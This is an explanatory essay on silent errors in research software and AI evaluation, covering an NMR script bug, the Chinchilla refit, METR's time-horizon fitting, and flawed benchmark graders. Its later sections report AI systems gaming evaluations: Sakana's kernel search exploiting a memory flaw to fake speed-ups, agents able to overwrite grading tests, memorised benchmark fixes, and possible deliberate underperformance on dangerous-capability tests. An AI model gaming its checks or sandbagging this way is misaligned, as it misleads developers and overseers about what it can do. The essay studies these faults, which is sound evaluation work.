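files    = list of all output files      # order depends on the computer
energies = energy from each "freq" file, in that order
shifts   = shift from each "nmr" file, in that order
weights  = weight for each energy        # low energy, large weight
average  = weights[1] × shifts[1] + weights[2] × shifts[2] + ...
```

The last line is right only if both lists contain the conformers in the same order. Windows 10 sorted the files by name, so the lists matched. Linux does not guarantee any order. Sorting depends on the file system, according to Python's documentation as quoted on the mailing list of WLUG, a New Zealand Linux users' group. When the orders differ, the script applies one conformer's weight to another's shift.

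In an invented example, a molecule has two conformers, one with a shift of 170 ppm and the other with a shift of 176 ppm and an energy one kilocalorie per mole higher. At room temperature their weights are 84% and 16%, so the average shift is 170.9 ppm. If the weights are swapped, it is 175.1 ppm. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest shifts of the conformers, so the wrong value never looks absurd.

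The script read each conformer's number from the file name and stored it, but never compared the numbers in the two lists. The corrected version by Willoughby, Luo and Sun (2019) sorts the files and stops if the numbers do not match.

Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, discovered the error while verifying calculations by the chemist Philip Williams's group on compounds from cyanobacteria. Luo's results differed from the group's, and students then found that the answer depended on which computer ran the script. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, it gave the correct value, 173.2, on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, but 172.7 on macOS Mojave and 172.4 on Ubuntu 16. Rerunning the script exposed the error only because the computers listed the files in different orders.

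An error of less than 1 ppm is small, but Williams's group was trying to tell apart eight forms of a molecule that are hard to distinguish by NMR. Chemistry World adds that the error could be larger for other molecules, because the script can mismatch any two conformers.

*A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* (Bender, 2019) reported that 158 studies had cited the 2014 guide. These studies are worth checking, but they may not all contain errors. Some cited the guide without using the script, as the New Zealand chemist Rob Keyzers had done, and researchers who ran the script on Windows 10 should have got the right answer.

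### New studies and old papers

Interpretability research and AI evaluation also rely on a few common libraries and harnesses, and a correction to such a tool helps everyone who uses the new version. The 2026 dementia study, for example, used 3dClustSim with the improved noise curve because AFNI's developers recommend it. All three brain-imaging packages now support permutation tests. A correction spreads less easily when people keep their own downloaded copies, as with the NMR script. Nature Protocols published an *Addendum* (2020) to the guide, and a registry of research tools carries a warning (RRID, *Willoughby–Hoye Python Scripts A-D*), but a chemist with an old copy has to come across one of these notices to learn of the bug.

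Repeating an analysis in a second package can reveal some faults. *Erratum* (Bowring, Maumet and Nichols, 2020) describes an earlier reanalysis by the same researchers of three published fMRI studies in AFNI, FSL and SPM, which showed that the choice of software can change a study's results. But all three packages made the same assumption about noise, so agreement between them would have been no evidence that the assumption was right. Researchers needed data with a known answer to show that it was wrong.

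Correcting a tool does not correct the papers already published using it. In their 2016 fMRI study, Eklund and colleagues wrote that the doubtful analyses were unlikely to be redone, because so few researchers had archived or shared their data. They reanalysed four sets of data from real tasks, and the results suggest what a wider recheck might find. With a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.01, one cluster had a p-value of 0.018 by FSL's usual method but 0.249 by the permutation test, so it was no longer significant. For the studies they could not recheck, they could only advise readers to distrust results that barely reached significance and give more credit to large clusters with very small p-values.

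The Hawaiʻi team urged everyone who had used the NMR script to check their results with the corrected version. Keyzers promised to look over his data even though his group had not used the script. It is unclear how many others checked their data. Outsiders cannot easily tell which papers need checking, because chemists rarely report which operating system they used.

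## Faulty curve fits in scaling laws and AI time horizons

People who reuse a published curve rarely refit it, so a fitting error can spread as widely as a bug in a shared program. This happened with two of the best-known curves in AI research. The first, published in 2022, gives a rule for balancing a language model's size against the amount of text used to train it. The second relates an AI system's chance of completing a task to the time the task takes a person. Forecasters extend the trend in these task-length results to predict when AI will handle projects that last weeks or months.

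### The Chinchilla scaling law

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training text.

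To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on a quarter as much text. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, they varied the size while keeping the computing budget fixed, and they fitted a formula to the results:

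L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training data. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the best N and D are the values that minimize L while N × D stays fixed. The best N then grows as the compute budget raised to the power a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and N and D should grow at the same rate.

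### Recovering the data from a chart

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checked the third method. They took their data from a chart in the original paper. Each dot represented a training run, with its position showing the model's size and the computing used, and its colour showing the loss. They converted the chart to a file format that stores every dot's coordinates and colour, then used the axes and colour scale to work out the values for each run. Because the scale had only 256 colours, they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01.

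This gave them 245 runs. They left out five with very little text for their size and unusually high losses, although including them did not change the main conclusions. Fitting the same formula to the other 240 gave different coefficients:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
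| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

B changed the most, but its estimate is too uncertain for the change to be statistically significant by itself. The changes in E and β are each statistically significant.

The published formula conflicts with the model its authors built, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the formula gives an optimum of about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or nearly 60 tokens per parameter, and this ratio rises with larger budgets. The refitted formula gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's actual figures.

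The published confidence interval for a was also far too narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. The refit gave an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

### An optimiser that stopped too early

After the first version of the critique appeared, Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors, explained what had gone wrong. An optimiser, the program that fits the curve, starts from a guess and adjusts the coefficients step by step to reduce the error. It stops when further steps make almost no difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over the data points instead of adding it up. The same coefficients give the best fit either way, but with 400 points, averaging makes every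 improvement 400 times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached that fit. The default settings in S-Plus caused much the same problem in the air pollution studies.

Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. To measure uncertainty, the team had refitted the formula to many random resamples of its data and looked at how much the coefficients varied. Each refit stopped soon after it started, so the coefficients stayed close to their starting values and varied little from one refit to the next.

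Besiroglu and colleagues found a second, simpler mistake. The paper rounded β to 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. For a training set of 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the B/D^β term about 13% too large. Rounding accounted for most of the poor fit they first noticed. On a scale where higher is better, the rounded coefficients scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880. But rounding was an error in reporting, and using the unrounded coefficients still led to a recommendation of far too much training text.

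### What the refit changed

The correction strengthened the paper's main recommendation, because all three methods now gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The findings had informed the design of Google's Gemini models, among others, and developers who followed the 20-to-1 rule were relying on a result that the bug had not affected. At Chinchilla's scale, even a developer who followed the faulty formula would have needed only about 13% more computing to reach the same loss, according to the refitted formula.

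The bug mattered more to researchers who used the coefficients themselves, for example to test theories of why scaling laws exist or to divide computing between training a model and running it. It also hid how uncertain the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was. For training runs of 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, the refit is consistent with ratios from 4 to 40.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports another discrepancy in the original paper, which listed the size and internal dimensions of 50 models. A standard formula for calculating size from those dimensions gave a different answer for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Changing a single 4 in the formula to a 5 reproduced 44 of the 50 published sizes. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 with every set of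 sizes tested.

They then distorted the sizes to see what would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant across computing budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise or fall with the budget, because the addition is a much larger share of a small model than of a big one. This additive error is more dangerous for a scaling law, since developers use small models to plan much larger ones.

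Other scaling laws are often harder to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to replicate their results. Its experiments also showed that choices in training, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. AI systems usually work much faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for 12 hours.

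In early 2026 METR used about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks took people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR timed skilled people on most of them and had researchers estimate the times for the rest. Each AI system typically attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt passed or failed. Faulty tasks and graders can distort these results before anyone fits a curve.

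METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% for very short tasks to 0% for very long ones. Its formula is equivalent to:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.) Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

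horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.5 the expression in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. For p = 0.8 the expression is 1/4. If a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1 it would be three hours. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

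### An unwanted penalty on the slope

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program multiplied a measure of fit by 10, subtracted β², and chose the values of h and β that made the total as large as possible. Subtracting β² favoured smaller slopes, even when they fitted the results slightly worse.

Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose, to stop a model from fitting noise, and call it regularisation. But METR had no good reason to push the slope towards zero, because a slope of zero would mean that long tasks are no harder than short ones. METR called the penalty a modelling mistake. The error was silent, since the program ran normally and drew smooth curves, but it is a borderline case between a bug and a bad choice of method. METR fixed it by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

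The penalty made every curve too shallow, but each curve still had to pass near most of the results. Suppose a strong system completes 80% of two-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a slope of 1 falls to 50% at 8 hours. With a slope of 0.9, it falls more slowly and reaches 50% at about 9 hours 20 minutes. Now suppose a weak system completes 20% of two-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 30 minutes with a slope of 1 and at about 26 minutes with a slope of 0.9. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. It also lowered most 80% horizons.

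Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The error also exaggerated progress slightly, because it widened the gap between weak and strong models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Going from 4 minutes to 14.5 hours takes 7.8 doublings, while going to 12 hours takes 7.5.

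### Uncertainties larger than the bug

Finding one mistake led METR to look for other weaknesses in the estimates. Several turned out to matter more than the penalty:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the slope, now removed | Up to 20% lower after the fix |
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
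| Using only unpublished tasks | Usually a change of 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

METR considers task selection the most important factor. It had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so a handful of results could greatly change the estimate for a strong model. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 40% drop in the table came almost entirely from removing five published machine-learning tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine.

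The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. METR showed this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

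METR tried several other curves and tested how well each predicted results on a family of related tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI systems predicted them best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. The shared-slope curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of a little over 8 hours.

The human times are rough too. METR found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. But in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

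Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the more basic assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time humans need increases. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

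### The trend and its users

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon, because even a twofold error is small compared with the total growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. In a note on the method's limits, one of the main authors on METR's original paper wrote that the long-run trend was the important result, and that comparing models whose horizons differ by 10 or 20% made little sense.

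That paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It projected that AI would complete one-month software tasks (167 hours of work) between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

Both the seven-month doubling time and the 12-hour horizon are now out of date. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in METR's new assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The penalty on the slope matters little to such projections. Even at one doubling every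 seven months, an error like the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would move a projected date by only about two months, and faster growth would make the shift smaller.

Many people rely on these figures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes them, so a mistake by METR also ends up in Epoch's database. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which informs policymakers about research on AI's capabilities and risks.

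The correction does not seem to have overturned any of their main conclusions. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Cotra raised this to more than 100 hours, citing the corrected 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 but warning against taking that figure literally. Cotra also gave weight to the raw results, which did not depend on the curve and in which the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once.

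Forecasts depend much more on how people extend the trend. According to METR's note on limitations, changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about whether the doublings in time horizon speed up, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Others doubt that the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap depends mainly on how far METR's self-contained, automatically graded tasks resemble the messier work inside those companies, and it is too large for a better curve fit to close.

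## Errors in the code that scores AI systems

METR fits its curves to passes and failures produced by an evaluation harness and a grader. METR found that the unwanted penalty on the slope changed recent time horizons by up to 20%, but faults in harnesses and graders have changed other scores by much more. Some of these faults hide an ability that a model has, and others give it credit for work it did not do.

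### One task, from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one that concerns pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had complained that pylint's diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data a variable holds. An AI system has to fix this, and something can go wrong at each of four steps.

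The harness first builds the prompt, which here is the user's complaint. A prompt can omit something the grader requires. In a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original programmers fixed three faults at once. The prompt describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The code that assembles prompts can also fail silently. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own program for testing whether small changes to a question alter a model's answers. One change was to the style of the answer labels, but the scoring code built its prompts separately and did not apply it. On two benchmarks, every "changed" prompt was therefore identical to the original. The models would have looked perfectly stable, because identical prompts get identical answers. A check for unchanged prompts had found almost none because it read the prompts from a different file.

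Next, the harness prepares the environment, a copy of pylint as it was before the fix. If the environment has the wrong operating system or Python version, some tests fail whatever the AI system does. The harness can also leave the correct answer somewhere the AI system can reach it.

During the run, a program called a scaffold, or agent framework, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. If the scaffold misreads commands or cuts off long output, a capable model may fail.

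Finally, the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. The pylint tests import a function called *get_annotation*, a name that the original programmers chose and the prompt does not mention. A model that repairs the diagrams but gives its function another name fails, because the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagram.

### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific papers from the original code and data. An agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025 the benchmark's developers reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%. On 3 December they reported a score of 95% for the same model and declared the benchmark solved.

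Sayash Kapoor, one of the developers, explained in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* why the score rose from 42% to 95%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had replaced the developers' standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. Grading therefore accounts for 17 of the 53 points, or about a third. Its share might have been smaller if the team had corrected the grading first, because an agent that cannot get the code to run has no correct answers to regrade.

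The main grading fault was that the grader could reject correct answers for tiny numerical differences. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall. This was a reasonable precaution, but some programs give exactly the same result every time, so the interval has no width. If all three runs gave 0.8134, for example, the grader would reject 0.81340001. The grader also rejected valid interpretations of other, ambiguous questions. The team checked the model's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and accepted them all. It removed a ninth task because the data it needed were no longer online.

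When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%, so they seldom got far enough for these faults to matter. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks correctly in ways the developers had not expected, and the grader marked these solutions wrong. The faults that Carlini reported had all lowered the score, but a search through failed tasks cannot find wrong answers that the grader accepted.

The new scaffold was a change of method, not a bug fix. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points, from 51%. With the standard scaffold, the older Opus 4.1 had scored higher than Opus 4.5. The developers were unsure why, but suggested that detailed instructions written for weaker models may hold back a stronger one, or that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code.

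### Passing without doing the task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven, an agent could pass a task without the ability the task was meant to test, or fail despite having it. Seven of the ten had graders that could misjudge whether the agent had succeeded.

A simple example is τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse these requests and leave the booking alone, so the grader checks that the booking records are unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies also leaves them unchanged, and it passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

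The other faults they measured affected scores by very different amounts:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software development) | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | 100% possible without solving any task |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | Grader accepts signs of an attack that may not have worked | 33 points too high |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
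| WebArena (use of websites) | Grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty replies | Up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites have changed, so 13 of 46 tasks no longer work | 28 points too low for a leading agent |

In CVE-Bench, one type of attack makes a database pause and uses the length of the delay to work out its contents. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but the log records the command whether or not the database carried it out. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, which an agent could not read without the password but could overwrite with a test that always passes.

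Only some of these are coding errors. The τ-bench grader applied the rule its developers had chosen, but that rule was too weak. OSWorld's grader stopped working because website owners redesigned their sites. The scores mislead users either way, but a programmer looking for bugs might find none in τ-bench and could have found none in OSWorld when it was released.

A grader that examines only an agent's final result can miss a safety problem even when it scores that result correctly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent may take harmful or costly steps on the way to a correct result.

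### Sakana AI's fast GPU programs

AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), where small programs called kernels do the arithmetic. Faster kernels make models cheaper to run. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels, test them and improve the best ones over many rounds. The company claimed that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software.

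Outsiders who tried the kernels could not confirm this. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims* (2025). In *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) credits a reader who examined some of the kernels with noticing that the system had bypassed the check for correct answers. Sakana then apologised and confirmed that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", in a statement reproduced in Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

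*KernelBench v0.1*, by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which developed the benchmark that Sakana used, describes how a kernel can pass without calculating anything. The harness runs a trusted program and the new kernel on the same input, then compares their outputs. If the harness reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the trusted program's answer, a kernel that does nothing appears to be correct and extremely fast.

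In most of the cases so far, a bug affected a result by accident. Sakana's system, however, generated many kernels and kept the fastest ones that passed, so once a kernel exploited the fault, the search favoured it. Classifiers trained on leaked labels learn to rely on processing errors for much the same reason. Before the announcement, Sakana had caught its system cheating in another way, with kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had discarded those results, but the search could still find other exploits.

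A GPU's maximum speed can expose some of these false results. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the usual precision, so a kernel that seems to finish the multiplication in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the full calculation.

In September 2025 Sakana's researchers published a revised paper with a stricter benchmark, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their improved system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the original tasks, but only 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that exploited such flaws had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The evidence no longer supported the claim that had made the system famous, although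 the system could still write useful kernels.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of faulty problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of AI models' programming ability. But in the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI asked whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

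It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- 35.5% had tests that required a particular way of writing the solution, as in the pylint example.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the prompt did not mention, as in the SymPy example.
- 5.1% had other faults.

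These percentages describe problems that were difficult for o3, so they do not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If models could solve every other problem and none of these 82, the top score would be about 84%, only about three points above the 80.9% the best model had already reached. The remaining differences between leading models were therefore hard to interpret.

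The audit focused on undeserved failures, but the benchmark's tests also accepted some wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems without a correct fix. Correcting for such errors changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training, which is known as contamination. This would distort the scores even if every test were perfect. OpenAI probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem word for word, for at least some of the tasks.

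Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but together they favor a model that has memorized the original fix, because it can supply the function names that the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called *edit_only* that the prompt did not ask for, and the model's chain of thought included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Correcting the tests would remove this advantage, but the model would still have the solutions memorized.

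OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and it stopped reporting them. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

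Some of these faults also made the test too easy. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often complained that the tests checked too little of the requested work, so an incomplete solution could pass.

### A perfect score for not answering

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Its bias score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the answers tend to follow stereotypes, a negative score means they tend to go against them, and 0 means no bias. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some of the company's models scored 0, which the team first took as progress.

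One of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the team had checked that the models were answering the questions at all, but they were not. A model that gives no answers does not lean towards or away from stereotypes, so the bias scores were technically correct but useless. Anthropic did not say why the models gave no answers, so the cause may have been a coding error or the models' own behaviour. An engineer had already spent a full week building and testing the evaluation, partly because Anthropic had found a bug in a simplified version of BBQ that other researchers had published.

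BBQ is especially vulnerable because a broken test may also produce the best possible result. On a mathematics test, a model that gives no answers scores zero, which leads someone to investigate. When Li and colleagues changed details in BBQ that should not affect a fair model's answers, an unchanged score could mean either that the model was fair or that the test was not working.

The researchers' own program also had trouble reading answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies. It counted the rest as wrong, so the score depended heavily on how the model phrased its replies.

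Repairing the program introduced a new bug. The revised code retrieved the probabilities of only each model's most likely next words. If no permitted answer was among them, the program assigned every permitted answer a probability of zero, so the measured effect of rewording a question became exactly zero. Li and colleagues found this by inspecting the individual probabilities after a rerun. Their study covers only two small models and five benchmarks, so it shows that such errors occur in safety tests but not how often.

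### A robot penalised for succeeding

A bug in a safety test can also make the more capable system look more dangerous. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) audited VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models that control simulated robots. The robots carry out household-style tasks, and the grader adds 10 points to a model's safety cost for each unsafe event, such as an object falling over. A lower cost is supposed to mean a safer model.

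The grader decided whether an object had fallen by comparing its final position with a stored starting position, which was often wrong. In one group of tasks, the stored position was about 7 centimetres too high, and a drop of more than 5 centimetres counted as a fall, so the grader counted the objects as fallen before the robot moved. In another group, the program stored the random direction an object initially faced, then turned the object without updating the record. It also read the four numbers that describe a rotation in the wrong order, which made the check too sensitive.

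Jiang ran the grader on a robot that never moved. The grader recorded a fall in all 1,950 trials with objects from the first group and in 87% of trials with teapots from the second group. A newer version recorded no falls.

The older grader checked for falls only after a robot had completed its task. A successful robot paid the false penalty, while one that failed paid nothing. Jiang scored the same recorded runs of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with both versions:

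| Grader | Safety cost of π0 | Safety cost of SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Newer version | 1.1 | 15.3 |

The ranking reversed even though neither robot's behavior had changed. When Jiang removed only the fall penalty from the older scores, the difference between the models almost disappeared. The newer version may also be wrong, because it counts a fall only when an object tilts by more than 30 degrees and its code still contains the wrong starting positions. Jiang therefore does not treat either ranking as a measure of safety.

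VLA-Arena's developers described the new version as a "Bug fix (non-breaking change)", which would not have led users to expect different rankings. Of the 30 entries on the leaderboard, 26 have scores that the older grader could have produced. It may not have produced all 26, but most of the leaderboard is in doubt.

### When a low score looks like good news

A developer usually wants its model to score well, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, it welcomes a low score because that supports releasing the model with fewer safeguards. If a bug makes the score too high, the developer may delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards. That is expensive, and repeated false alarms can make people ignore real ones, but an alarming result also gives the developer a strong reason to look for a mistake.

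If a bug makes a model score too low on a test of dangerous capabilities, the result is reassuring and nobody has a particular reason to question it. If the developer then releases a dangerous model with too few safeguards, the harm may be hard to reverse, and people outside the company would bear much of it. The error in CVE-Bench, which exaggerated agents' ability to attack websites, was therefore less dangerous than an equally large underestimate would have been.

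When other researchers repeated Meta's tests of its models' hacking ability, a reassuringly low score of 5% on one set of tasks rose to 100%, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The cause was poor elicitation rather than a known bug. Meta had not drawn out what the model could do. The model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's test could not have established that. A harness that blocked the model's commands could have produced the same 5%.

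Tests that reject correct answers have already formed part of a dangerous-capability assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of whether the model could do dangerous autonomous AI research. Faulty tests are probably more common in that subset than in the rest of the benchmark, because a problem with a faulty test looks hard, and they would have made the model look less capable. The effect on the decision was probably small, because the model had already roughly reached the thresholds below which benchmark scores alone could rule out the higher risk level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff and their impressions of the model's work.

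Anthropic also took precautions against a model that holds back. It tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score. It also had another model look for refusals and deliberate mistakes in 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. These measures help if one version refuses to cooperate, but they are much less useful against a bug in the harness, which can lower every version's score.

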